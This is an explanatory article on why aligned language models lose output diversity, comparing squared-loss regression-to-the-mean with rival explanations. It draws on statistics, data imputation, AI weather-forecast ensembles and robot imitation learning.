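# Does squared-loss prediction explain the loss of output diversity in aligned generative models, and when is that loss a safety problem?

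## What is the loss of output diversity, and what is the squared-loss explanation of it?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, tend to give the same few answers to requests that have many good ones. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked for a joke about coffee five times, and each time the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged. The paper's project page shows Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, which come from three different companies, all giving that joke. A forum post, *What’s up with different LLMs generating near-identical answers?*, reports that three models from those companies all answered a request for "a funny joke" with the one about atoms that make up everything. Researchers call this a loss of output diversity, or mode collapse when a model's outputs concentrate on one or a few of the many acceptable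 answers (the mode of a distribution is its most common value).

One explanation comes from statistics, where a good predictor varies less than the thing it predicts. Whether that explains the coffee joke depends on how a language model generates an answer.

### How a language model produces an answer

A model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far, $x$, it computes a score $z_i$ for every token $y_i$ in its vocabulary, and a function known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

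$$p(y_i \mid x) = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation until the answer ends. The model therefore defines a distribution over possible answers, and a user sees one draw from it.

The symbol $\tau$ is the temperature, which is set when the model generates text. Suppose a model at temperature 1 answers "Name a tree" with oak 60% of the time, pine 30% and birch 10%. Temperature 0.5 squares those probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, giving 78%, 20% and 2%. Near temperature 0 the answer is almost always oak, and above 1 the three probabilities move closer together. Two other settings exclude unlikely tokens before the model samples. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p.

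Users cannot always control the diversity of a model's answers by setting the temperature. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) put 96 one-word questions to 105 models, then repeated them with the temperature set to 0. The answers stayed as spread out as before for 47 of the models, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on.

Training determines the scores, usually in four stages. In the first, pre-training, developers adjust the model to give high probability to the token that actually came next, over a huge body of text. They minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of $-\log p$ over those tokens, where $p$ is the probability the model gave each one. This method is called likelihood training. It produces a base model, which continues text well but does not reliably answer questions. The second stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), applies the same loss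 to a chosen set of example answers.

Preference tuning comes next and trains the model to produce answers people like. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from the comparisons to score answers, and developers tune the language model towards high scores. A KL penalty usually keeps the tuned model close to the reference model, which is the model before this stage. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the language model to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

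The last stage is reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, such as a maths solution or code that must pass tests. The model gets a reward when its answer passes the check. Training varies between laboratories, but OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model with a published checkpoint after each stage, follows this order.

### Three kinds of diversity

Complaints about sameness conflate three things that can vary separately. One is diversity within a prompt, which is how much a model's answers differ when it gets the same request repeatedly. A model that tells the coffee joke five times out of five lacks this kind of diversity.

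Another kind of diversity is across prompts, in particular across answers about different people. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, gave six models the profiles of 93,901 participants in the World Values Survey and had them predict each person's life satisfaction. Diversity here is how much the predictions differ from person to person, and a model with no randomness could in principle match the true variation.

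Randomness in a model's answers to one prompt also does not make up for sameness across the people it simulates. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each from the attributes of one real participant in the European Social Survey. Real people with the same profile disagree a good deal, but asking a model repeatedly about one profile produced only 12% as much variation.

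Diversity can also be measured between models. Across all of Parikh's models, oak made up 95% of the answers to "Name a tree", while 31% of people in an older American study gave it as their first answer. When asked to pick any word, the models picked "serendipity" 46% of the time. Within-prompt and between-model diversity need separate names because a model can lack one while adding to the other. Claude Fable 5 answered "gouda" in all eight runs when asked for a cheese, so its own answers had no variety, but it made the answers across models more varied because most other models did not say gouda. A model can also vary its answers but choose from the same few options as other models. When Parikh counted only each model's most frequent answer, the diversity across models was equivalent to having 2.2 equally common answers per question, compared with 8.9 for people. Those people were American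 undergraduates around 2004, and a broader group would probably have given more varied answers.

### Measuring it

For numerical answers, the simplest measure is the SD ratio, the standard deviation of the model's outputs divided by that of real outcomes. A ratio below 1 means the outputs vary too little. Among people with similar incomes, Powdthavee found an average standard deviation in life satisfaction of 2.168, compared with 0.864 for GPT-5.6 Luna (a ratio of 0.40) and 1.642 for Gemini 3.8 Flash (0.76). *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) computes the ratio for each question and reports medians from 0.49 to 0.99 across four datasets. These medians slightly overstate the spread because they exclude questions on which the model gave every participant the same answer, of which one dataset had 28.

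Standard deviation isn't defined for words, so *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures diversity by the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. Its collision ratio is that chance for the model divided by the chance for the target population, the people or texts the model is supposed to resemble. A ratio above 1 means too little diversity, and a ratio below 1 means too much.

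In an invented example, people name oak, pine, maple and birch equally often, while a model answers oak 90% of the time and pine 10%. Two people agree with probability $4 \times 0.25^2 = 0.25$, and two model answers agree with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. The collision ratio is $0.82/0.25$, or about 3.3.

| Measure | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that two answers coincide | 0.25 | 0.82 |
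| Effective number of answers (1 divided by that chance) | 4 | 1.2 |
| Average pairwise distance (same = 0, different = 1) | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Vendi score | 4 | 1.4 |

Longer answers rarely match word for word, so researchers use a separate model to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that lies close to those of texts with similar meanings. They then average the distance or similarity over all pairs of answers. This average is easy to misread. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, drew 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, the average similarity within a model's 50 answers was above 0.8. Answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, so 0.8 looks like evidence of very little diversity.

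But two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format, even when their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked only at pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those pairs also had similarity scores above 0.8. The original same-request pairs passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after the correction. Without a human comparison group, though, nobody can tell how much of a raw similarity score reflects a loss of diversity.

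The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, took over from ecology, combines the pairwise similarities differently. For $n$ answers, write the similarities into an $n \times n$ table, divide by $n$, and find the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the result, which behave like the shares of separate "species" of answer. The score is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big),$$

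which is 1 when all the answers are identical and $n$ when no two have anything in common. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) groups it with the measures that have a reading as an effective number of distinct items. That reading is its advantage over average distance. With two, four and eight equally common and unrelated answers, the average distance goes 0.50, 0.75, 0.875 and soon has nowhere left to go, while the Vendi score goes 2, 4, 8.

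Effective numbers still depend on what one counts. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, and 80.5% of the responses compared time to a river. Some responses listed several comparisons. Counting every item on these lists gives an effective number of 6.2, and counting only the 617 responses that settled on one metaphor gives 1.9.

### The squared-loss explanation

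Squared error is a training loss equal to the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. Suppose two people have the same age, sex and occupation, but one earns \$20,000 and the other \$60,000. A predictor that has only those three facts must give both the same figure, and the figure with the smallest average squared error is \$40,000. In general, the prediction that minimizes average squared error is the conditional mean, $E[Y|X]$, which is the average outcome $Y$ among all cases that share the same known information $X$. The predictions vary less than the incomes because they leave out differences between people with the same $X$.

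Xie and Xie (2025), in *Variance reduction in output from generative AI*, extend this kind of reasoning to chatbots. They write that generative models are "inherently prone to the phenomenon of 'regression toward the mean'", and *When artificial intelligence makes everything similar* (2026), the version accepted by the *Chinese Journal of Sociology*, keeps the wording. In its strongest form, the claim is that any model built for accuracy on average will return something close to the typical answer for a situation, and that this narrowing comes from the goal of prediction itself rather than from any particular company's data or training recipe. Xie and Xie argue from average accuracy, finite model size and decoding settings, and do not mention squared error. The squared-loss explanation is a more precise version of their claim, which makes it possible to show that it is wrong.

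Some recent evidence fits the squared-loss explanation well. Suchecki and Florès collected synthetic answers from two models and found that they correlated more strongly with the estimated average answer of people with the same profile (0.59 and 0.55) than real people's own answers did (0.44). They do not claim to know which part of training causes this.

The coffee joke fits less well, because jokes can't be averaged. The nearest equivalent in text is the most typical answer, which is a mode, not a mean. In the income example, a conditional-mean predictor outputs \$40,000, which neither person earns. A mode-collapsed generator always outputs the same one of the two real incomes, \$20,000 or \$60,000. Both reduce the spread, but squared error would produce only the \$40,000 answer.

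Skobelev and colleagues point out that if the narrowing is "inherent", training on more and more examples from the target population need not remove it. This can be tested, and their own experiments suggest the opposite.

### Rival explanations

Several other causes could produce the same symptom, and more than one may be at work.

The simplest explanation is narrow training data. Jiang and colleagues suggest that laboratories may share data sources or train on each other's synthetic text, and *mode collapse*, an online note, argues that models pick up ChatGPT's habits from the ChatGPT text now spread across the internet. Word frequency alone does not explain the loss. Parikh estimates that a program drawing from the models' own pool of answers in proportion to each word's frequency in text would give the top answer 12% of the time on average, whereas the models gave it 63% of the time. "Potato"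 is a more common word than "carrot", yet it was only 4 of 828 answers to "Name a vegetable".

Reward maximisation may also explain the loss of diversity. Preference tuning trains a model to produce whatever scores highest, so an answer with a slightly better score can end up with nearly all the probability. Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to an earlier step, when raters judge the text, because raters tend to prefer familiar text over equally good but less usual text. This typicality bias, as they call it, would narrow a model's answers even if the reward model and the optimisation were perfect.

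Finally, decoding settings such as a low temperature can narrow an output distribution that training left broad. Xie and Xie include this in their explanation, but providers can change these settings quickly, so it seems wrong to call the effect inherent. Other defaults may matter as much. Parikh could switch off step-by-step reasoning in 25 models, and 22 of them gave more conventional answers with it on.

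The explanations differ on when the narrowing should appear. If the data cause it, the base model's outputs should already lack diversity. If reward maximisation or rater bias causes it, diversity should drop at preference tuning. If decoding causes it, the narrowing should disappear when the temperature is raised. The squared-loss explanation, taken literally, predicts narrowing from pre-training onwards.

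### What would count as a safety problem

Some researchers treat sameness as a safety matter in itself. Jiang and colleagues describe the gradual homogenisation of human thought as a long-term AI safety risk. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) defines homogenisation as a mismatch between what a model generates and a target distribution, which can be reality or "what we want reality to be". It focuses mainly on harm to minoritised groups.

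Under a narrower and more useful test, a loss of diversity is a safety problem if it opens a route to serious harm or disables a safeguard, and a quality problem if it only makes output dull. The coffee joke is only a quality problem. Suppose instead that a company has one model check another's code for security holes, and both miss the same hole because they learned from similar data. These are correlated errors, mistakes that several copies or models make on the same inputs, and they mean the check gave less protection than the company believed. Jiang and colleagues similarly warn that ensembles, groups of models whose answers developers combine for variety, may not provide much variety if the models' training overlaps.

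Whether low diversity is a problem also depends on the target distribution. "What is seven times eight?" has one right answer, so a model loses nothing by always giving it. When a user asks for help with a nerve agent, developers want a much narrower distribution of answers than the one in human writing, so a collision ratio far above 1, measured against that writing, would be desirable.

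## Why do squared-error predictions spread less than the outcomes they predict?

The two people in the earlier example earn \$20,000 and \$60,000. In thousands of dollars, guessing 40 for both gives errors of 20 and 20, and an average squared error of 400. Guessing 50 for both gives errors of 30 and 10, and an average squared error of 500. The extra 100 is the square of the distance between the two guesses. Any other guess also adds the square of its distance from 40, so guessing the average income gives the lowest average squared error.

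### The best guess is an average

Suppose first that a predictor knows nothing about a case and must choose one number $c$ for an outcome $Y$ with mean $\mu$. Write the error $Y-c$ as $(Y-\mu)+(\mu-c)$, square it and take the average. The cross term vanishes because $Y-\mu$ averages to zero, which leaves

$$E[(Y-c)^2] = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + (\mu-c)^2.$$

The variance does not depend on $c$, so the best choice is $c=\mu$. The textbook page *Mean Squared Error (MSE)* reaches the same answer by treating the error as a parabola in $c$ and finding its lowest point.

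If the predictor knows some facts $X$, the argument applies separately to each group of cases that share the same $X$. The best prediction for each group is the group's own mean, $E[Y|X]$, or $m(X)$ for short. Any other rule $g(X)$ pays a penalty:

$$E[(Y-g(X))^2] = E[(Y-m(X))^2] + E[(g(X)-m(X))^2].$$

Kempthorne (2016) proves this in *Prediction*, a set of MIT lecture notes, and concludes that no other predictor does as well as the conditional mean. Changing the predictions to look more like real data therefore always makes them less accurate.

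The prediction with the lowest average squared error may be a value that never occurs. If an outcome is 1 or 5 with equal chance, the best prediction is 3, which is always wrong by 2 and has an average squared error of 4. Predicting 5 every time is right in half the cases, but its average squared error is 8. Blau and Michaeli (2017) found the same effect in images in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*. They added noise to pictures of handwritten digits and computed the restoration with the lowest squared error. The result was blurry because it averaged all the digits that could have produced the noisy picture.

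Other losses besides squared error also reduce variety. Blau and Michaeli computed the single most probable restoration, which avoids averaging but still lost variety. Their collection included some blank pictures, and as they added more noise, a growing share of the restorations were blank. They also prove that no loss that compares an output with the true picture and has a single best answer can be relied on to reproduce the distribution of real pictures. Even where such a loss succeeds, some tiny change to the data makes it fail.

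### How much of the spread is lost

The error $Y-m(X)$ averages to zero within every group, so it is uncorrelated with the prediction. The variances of uncorrelated parts add up, which gives the law of total variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}(E[Y|X]) + E[\mathrm{Var}(Y|X)].$$

The first term measures how much the group means differ. The second, the residual variance, is the average variance within the groups. A conditional-mean predictor outputs the group means, so the variance of its predictions equals the first term. The predictions vary as much as the outcomes only if $X$ determines $Y$ exactly.

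Kempthorne's notes give the example of an assembly line that runs at a quarter, half or full capacity and breaks down between zero and three times a day. The best predictions under squared error for the three capacities are 1.20, 2.10 and 2.45 breakdowns. Daily breakdowns have a variance of 1.148, while the predictions have a variance of 0.261. The other 0.886 is variation between days at the same capacity (the notes misplace the decimal point and print 0.0886). The standard deviation is 0.51 for the predictions and 1.07 for the outcomes, an SD ratio of 0.48. The line has no breakdowns on 15% of days, but the lowest prediction is 1.20.

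For an ideal predictor, the SD ratio equals $R$, the correlation between prediction and outcome. Since the error is uncorrelated with the prediction, the covariance of $Y$ and $m(X)$ is just the variance of $m(X)$, and so

$$R = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(m)}{\mathrm{SD}(m)\,\mathrm{SD}(Y)} = \frac{\mathrm{SD}(m)}{\mathrm{SD}(Y)}.$$

*Same Person, Different Advice* (2026), an audit of financial advice from language models, uses the squared version, $\mathrm{Var}(m)=R^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)$, for the best linear prediction.

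Suppose $R$ is 0.5 and the outcomes have a standard deviation of 2. The predictions then have a standard deviation of 1, half that of the outcomes, and a quarter of the variance. The share of extreme values falls by a larger factor. If outcomes and predictions both follow a normal curve, 10% of outcomes lie above the outcomes' 90th percentile, but only about 0.5% of predictions do.

Predictions are less compressed when the predictor has better information. Xie and Xie had ChatGPT predict the 2004 incomes of 6,041 Americans. Given only age, race and gender, its predictions varied much less than the real incomes, and they varied more when the prompt added occupation and then past income. Xie and Xie explain this with the law of total variance, and write that total variance tends to rise as the context becomes more detailed. But the total variance of a fixed population doesn't depend on the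 context. Extra detail raises the variance of the conditional means and lowers the average variance around those means by the same amount, so the result is what one would expect from a system that outputs means. A system that drew each income at random from the correct conditional distribution would have produced the full spread even with the least informative prompt.

### Drawing an outcome instead of averaging

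Such a system would output one random draw, $Y'$, from the true conditional distribution. When the outcome is 1 or 5 with equal chance, it outputs 1 half the time and 5 half the time, and never 3. Across the population, its outputs have the same distribution as the real outcomes, so its SD ratio is 1.

The price is accuracy. The outcome and the draw have the same conditional mean, and their deviations from it are independent. Their covariance is therefore $\mathrm{Var}(m)$, and dividing by $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ gives a correlation of $R^2$. The squared error contains the residual variance twice, once for the outcome and once for the draw:

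$$E[(Y-Y')^2] = E[(Y-m)^2]+E[(Y'-m)^2] = 2\,E[\mathrm{Var}(Y|X)].$$

Blau and Michaeli prove this doubling for image restoration, and *Rethinking Lossy Compression* (2019) proves it for compressed files. In the 1-or-5 example, half the draws are right and half are wrong by 4, so the average squared error is 8 instead of 4.

A mean and a draw also differ in the slope of the line fitted to predict outcomes from a system's outputs. This slope is how much the outcome rises, on average, when the output rises by one, and it equals the correlation divided by the SD ratio. The table gives each value for an ideal system, with the figure for $R=0.5$ in brackets.

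| | Conditional mean | Random draw |
|---|---|---|
| SD ratio | $R$ (0.5) | 1 (1) |
| Correlation with the outcome | $R$ (0.5) | $R^2$ (0.25) |
| Slope of outcomes on outputs | 1 (1) | $R^2$ (0.25) |
| Squared error as a share of $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ | $1-R^2$ (0.75) | $2(1-R^2)$ (1.5) |

Predicting the overall mean for everyone gives a squared error of $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$, which is 1 on the table's scale. So when $R=0.5$, a system that reproduces the population perfectly has a larger squared error than one that ignores $X$ and always predicts the mean.

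Researchers can look for these signatures in language models' answers to surveys, but the SD ratio alone is not enough. Stretching the conditional means away from the overall average by a factor of $1/R$ restores the full standard deviation and keeps the correlation at $R$. The squared error is then $2(1-R)\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)$, which is 1.0 in the example, compared with 1.5 for the draw. *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021) makes the general point that a random draw is often not the most accurate way to restore the full distribution. The stretched predictions still give everyone with the same $X$ the same value, and the SD ratio does not measure this flaw.

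A low SD ratio can also come from how researchers collect the answers. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) treats each answer from a language model as the model's average answer for that case plus random noise, and studies the effect of averaging several answers. If a model draws correctly from the conditional distribution and $R$ is 0.5, averaging five answers per person lowers the SD ratio from 1 to 0.63, and averaging ten lowers it to 0.57. The ratio approaches 0.5 as the number of answers grows. The prompt can also lower the ratio. Powdthavee told each model to answer as the person "would most likely answer", which is an instruction to give a best guess rather than a draw from the distribution.

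### Galton's regression and James–Stein shrinkage

The phrase "regression toward the mean", which Xie and Xie apply to AI output, goes back to the statistician Francis Galton. In *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886), Galton compared the heights of 928 adult children with the average height of their parents, after scaling up the women's heights by 8%. On average, the children were two-thirds as far from the typical height as their parents were.

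Galton attributed this to heredity, with remote ancestors diluting the parents' contribution. But he also used his table to predict parents' heights from their children's, and found that the parents' average was only one-third as far from typical as the child's height. Senn (2011), in *Francis Galton and regression to the mean*, points out that the effect is therefore statistical, not genetic. A correlation of about 0.47 produces both fractions. Individual heights vary $\sqrt{2}$ times as much as the averages of two parents, so the slope is $0.47\times\sqrt{2}=0.67$ when predicting children from parents and $0.47/\sqrt{2}=0.33$ when predicting parents from children.

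Galton's regression to the mean does not make a population less varied. The children of very tall parents are on average closer to average height than their parents, but their heights vary, and some parents of average height have very tall children. Senn simulated blood pressure readings for 1,000 people on two occasions, with no treatment in between. The middle half of the readings covered about 11 mmHg both times, even though the 285 people with high first readings averaged over 2 mmHg lower on the second occasion. Other people had high readings the second time, which kept the spread about the same. Replacing each second reading with its predicted value would have reduced the spread.

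Shrinkage estimators are easier to confuse with the conditional mean, because the algebra is almost the same. They deal with a shortage of data. In the setting that Morris (1983), in *Parametric Empirical Bayes Inference*, describes, a statistician needs many similar quantities, such as the average income in each of thousands of small districts, and has a noisy estimate of each one. If the noise has variance $V$ and the true averages have variance $A$, the best correction moves every estimate a fraction

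$$B = \frac{V}{V+A}$$

of the way towards the overall average. The James–Stein estimator, published in 1961, works out the fraction from the data themselves. With three or more quantities and a fixed target to shrink towards, it has a lower expected total squared error than the raw estimates, whatever the true values are. Rasmusen (2021), in *Understanding Shrinkage Estimators*, explains the gain as a trade in which the statistician accepts some bias so that the estimates depend less on the luck of the sample.

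When $V$ equals $A$, the raw estimates have twice the variance of the true district averages, and the shrunken estimates have half that of the true averages. As the census interviews more people in each district, $V$ falls towards zero and the shrinkage disappears. But training the predictor on more records doesn't remove the compression in $E[Y|X]$, because two people with the same $X$ still get the same prediction. Reducing that compression requires a more informative $X$.

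### One best guess, or a population?

A patient who asks how long recovery will take wants one number close to the truth, and a conditional mean is a good answer. If a hospital predicts recovery times this way for a thousand patients, the predictions will vary less than the actual times. This smaller spread is not an error, but a manager would be wrong to treat the predictions as actual recovery times and conclude that almost nobody will need a bed for long.

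Statisticians meet this mistake when they fill gaps in data. van Buuren (2026), in *Predicting missing values. A good idea?*, simulated samples of 1,000 records, deleted half of the outcomes at random, and filled the gaps either with predictions or with predictions plus random noise. These are the results when the known facts explained 20% of the variance:

| | True data | Filled with predictions | Filled with draws |
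|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.04 | 0.82 | 1.04 |
| Share above the true 90th percentile | 10.0% | 5.4% | 10.1% |
| Correlation with one known fact | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Mean squared error | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Half of the values were real, which limited the compression. When the deletions fell mainly on records with high values of that known fact, the share above the 90th percentile dropped to 3.9%. The predictions also made the outcome look more closely related to the known facts than it was. They would still have been chosen over the draws if the criterion were squared error. Another simulation, in the section *Imputation is not prediction* of van Buuren's textbook, gives root-mean-square errors of 0.725 for predictions and 1.025 for draws, so the mean squared error of the draws is again about twice that of the predictions.

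These formulas describe an ideal predictor, and real software can depart from them in either direction. van Buuren ran the same test on missForest, a popular program that fills gaps with predictions, and got a standard deviation of 0.87, compared with the true 1.04. But softImpute, which also aims for accuracy, produced 1.73, with a squared error of 2.79. So a poor predictor's outputs can spread more than the outcomes even when it is trained for accuracy.

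To describe a country's students rather than score individuals, international school surveys such as PISA use plausible values, which are random draws from the range of abilities consistent with each student's answers. *What are plausible values and why are they useful?*, by von Davier, Gonzalez and Mislevy, describes how survey results suffer when analysts omit or misuse these values. They could not be justified as individual grades, because two students with identical answers can get different values.

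## Which AI systems really output averages, and which only train on squared error?

If a video shows a ball balanced on a ridge, equally likely to roll left or right, the next frame with the lowest expected squared error contains two half-transparent balls, one on each side. Early video-prediction software produced this kind of blur. The model in *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error* (2015), by Mathieu and colleagues, built each frame up from a coarse 4 × 4 version to a finer 32 × 32 one, but that alone did not remove the blur. The remedy was a different loss, which *Generation and Simulation of Yeast Microscopy Imagery with Deep Learning* (2021) describes as combining adversarial training, in which a second network learned to tell predicted frames from real ones, with a penalty for getting the contrast between neighbouring pixels wrong.

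A system outputs conditional means if it is trained to minimise squared error on the output itself and then returns the network's prediction unchanged. Some weather models and robot controllers meet both conditions. Many image generators also train on squared error, but they don't return the prediction directly as their output.

### Weather forecasts that smooth out storms

GraphCast, which Google DeepMind released in 2023, takes the state of the atmosphere at two moments and predicts about 86 million numbers that describe it six hours later. Feeding the output back in extends the forecast to ten days. Training minimises squared error, so the output estimates the average of all the weather that could follow. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Storm Eunice in February 2022. GraphCast's forecast, starting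 from conditions three and a half days earlier, made the storm too weak and too smooth.

Meteorologists call the cause a double penalty. A forecast that puts a storm in slightly the wrong place is wrong both where the storm is missing and where it should not be, while a forecast with no storm is wrong only in the first place. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) calculates the average squared error for a wave-like pattern of height $A$ that the forecast displaces by an angle $\varphi$, where 360° is a full wavelength. The error is $A^2(1-\cos\varphi)$ if the forecast includes the displaced pattern and $A^2/2$ if it leaves the pattern out, so omission gives a lower error whenever the displacement is between one-sixth and five-sixths of a wavelength. A displacement of 50 km is a quarter of a wavelength for a 200 km pattern of thunderstorms, but less than a hundredth for an 8,000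 km wave. Squared error therefore favours forecasts that keep the large wave and omit the thunderstorms.

The best forecast under squared error usually weakens a pattern rather than removing it. For single numbers, an ideal predictor's SD ratio (the SD of its forecasts divided by the SD of the outcomes) equals its correlation with the outcome. Subich and colleagues show that the same rule holds separately at each length scale. They also saw it emerge during training, when temperature patterns about 400 km across quickly lost strength, then regained part of it as the model got better at predicting them.

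Subich and colleagues then changed the loss so that it penalises errors in a pattern's strength separately from errors in its position. Fine-tuning GraphCast with this loss took about 26 GPU-days and improved its effective resolution from 1,250 km to 160 km. The fine-tuned model also predicted the strength of tropical cyclones better. But it still gives only one forecast, so a user sees a sharp storm in one place and no sign that it might go elsewhere.

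### When averaging hides a danger

Suppose a cyclone in the northern hemisphere is equally likely to pass just west or just east of a town. The town will get a 40 m/s wind from the south in the first case and from the north in the second, and these two winds average to zero. A warning service that relies on that average will issue no warning, although hurricane-force wind is certain. The shrinkage is itself a safety problem here because it disables a safeguard.

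Real forecasts have a milder form of this error. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) found that wind speeds computed from GraphCast's output were much too low on average, explaining that the speed of an average wind differs from the average speed. *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts*, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), reports a similar problem. Training an AI model over several consecutive forecast steps improved its cyclone tracks, but the model then greatly underestimated the storms' strength. Fine-tuning without the extra steps kept most of the track improvement and reduced the bias. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, August 2026) still described the underestimation as persistent in AI models.

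However, low forecasts of extreme events do not prove that a model fails at extremes. Climate researchers led by Zhang (2026) tested three AI models that each give a single forecast, and found that they underestimated record heat, cold and wind, especially when the previous record was broken by a wide margin. The researchers concluded that such models have trouble going beyond the conditions in their training data. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, reply that even a perfect forecast of the average would show this pattern. Suppose the forecast is 38°C and the true outcomes follow a normal curve around it with a standard deviation of 2°C. On days hotter than 40°C, the forecast is too low by 3.1°C on average, and on days hotter than 42°C it is too low by 4.7°C. The forecast is still the correct average, and these errors appear because the test selects days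 on which the outcome was far above it.

An average can also contain information about extremes that its own value doesn't show. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) uses the same method to convert each single forecast into a full set of probabilities, then compares the results. After conversion, the AI models had higher potential accuracy than the physics-based ones on record-breaking events, but people who receive the unconverted forecast don't get this benefit. The accuracy is only potential because the conversion uses the same outcomes that the forecasts are scored against.

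### Forecasting many possible outcomes

Weather services represent uncertainty with an ensemble, a set of forecasts for the same days that each show one possible outcome. A 30% chance of a storm appears as a full-strength storm in about 30% of the forecasts. GenCast, which Price and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, produces such an ensemble with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. Its individual forecasts of Typhoon Hagibis in 2019 were sharp even 15 days ahead, but the average of 50 of them was blurry and resembled GraphCast's forecast.

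To check whether an ensemble varies enough, forecasters divide its spread by the typical error of its average forecast. The ratio should be 1, and a lower ratio means the forecasts are too similar. GenCast's ratio was usually close to 1. Price and colleagues also made an ensemble by running GraphCast from slightly different starting conditions, and that ensemble's ratio was consistently below 1. They then estimated how much forecasts of extreme weather would save someone deciding whether to prepare. When preparing for extreme heat costs a twentieth of the damage it prevents, GenCast's next-day forecasts were worth 1.9 times as much as those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

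Google DeepMind's newer method does not use squared error. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, train a functional generative network (FGN), which receives 32 random numbers along with the current weather and gives a different forecast for each random draw. During training the network makes two forecasts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, of an outcome $y$, and the loss is an estimate of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

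$$\tfrac12\big(|x_1-y|+|x_2-y|\big)-\tfrac12|x_1-x_2|.$$

The last term lowers the loss when the two forecasts differ. For an outcome that is +1 or −1 with equal chance, two forecasts of 0 give a loss of 1. If each forecast is instead an independent draw of +1 or −1, the first part of the loss still averages 1, but the forecasts differ by 1 on average, so the expected loss falls to 0.5. Under squared error, the forecasts of 0 have the lower expected loss.

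FGN's CRPS was 6.5% better than GenCast's on average, and its ratio of spread to error stayed very close to 1. For the top 0.01% of values, FGN matched GenCast on temperature and beat it on wind speed. It is also eight times faster, because each forecast step takes only one pass through the network.

The hurricane model in Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) uses FGN. On average, its three-day forecasts of a cyclone's track, strength and wind structure are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Google DeepMind increased the ensemble from 50 forecasts per storm in 2025 to 1,000 in 2026 to include rare outcomes such as sudden strengthening. If the forecasts are independent draws from the correct distribution, an outcome with a 1-in-200 chance will be absent from a set of 50 forecasts 78% of the time, and from a set of 1,000 less than 1% of the time.

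*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested ensembles on the heat records of 2022. The table gives the share of records that were hotter than every forecast in the ensemble, at lead times of up to five days. The last column is the number of records that occurred divided by the number implied by the ensemble's probabilities three days ahead. A figure above 1 means the ensemble predicted too few records.

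| Ensemble | Records above every forecast | Records that occurred ÷ records forecast |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF physics model | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| The same, after statistical correction | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| GenCast, operational version | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 (FGN) | 9–17% | 0.97 |

In this test, only the physics-based ensemble had too little spread. After statistical correction, it missed records no more often than the AI ensembles did, but it predicted records too often.

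Van Velthoven and colleagues also tested 2022 forecasts, but scored them against a different reconstruction of the actual weather. At two days ahead, four AI ensembles scored 18% to 34% better than the physics ensemble on record heat, and 34% to 41% better on record cold. Results for wind were mixed, and a small version of GenCast scored 29% worse. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's advantage on heat came from assigning less probability to records that did not happen. On the records that did fall, it scored 3% worse than the physics ensemble. The physics ensemble also predicted the most extreme heat records about eight times too often, whereas Wessel and colleagues found that it predicted too few records. Some of this disagreement may come from the choice of reference data. When Van Velthoven and colleagues switched to the kind of data that Wessel and colleagues used, the number of record-heat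 cases fell from 5,129 to 3,514, and three of the four AI ensembles generally lost their lead at the record threshold. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) also notes that studies differ in their datasets, models, metrics and definitions of an extreme.

### Robots that steer between two safe paths

A robot can learn a task by copying recorded human demonstrations. In the simplest design, which *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes as regression, a network maps its view of the scene directly to motor commands. Suppose a pillar stands in the robot's way, and half the demonstrators steered safely around it by turning 20° left and the other half by turning 20° right. The output that minimizes squared error is the average, 0°, so the robot drives into the pillar.

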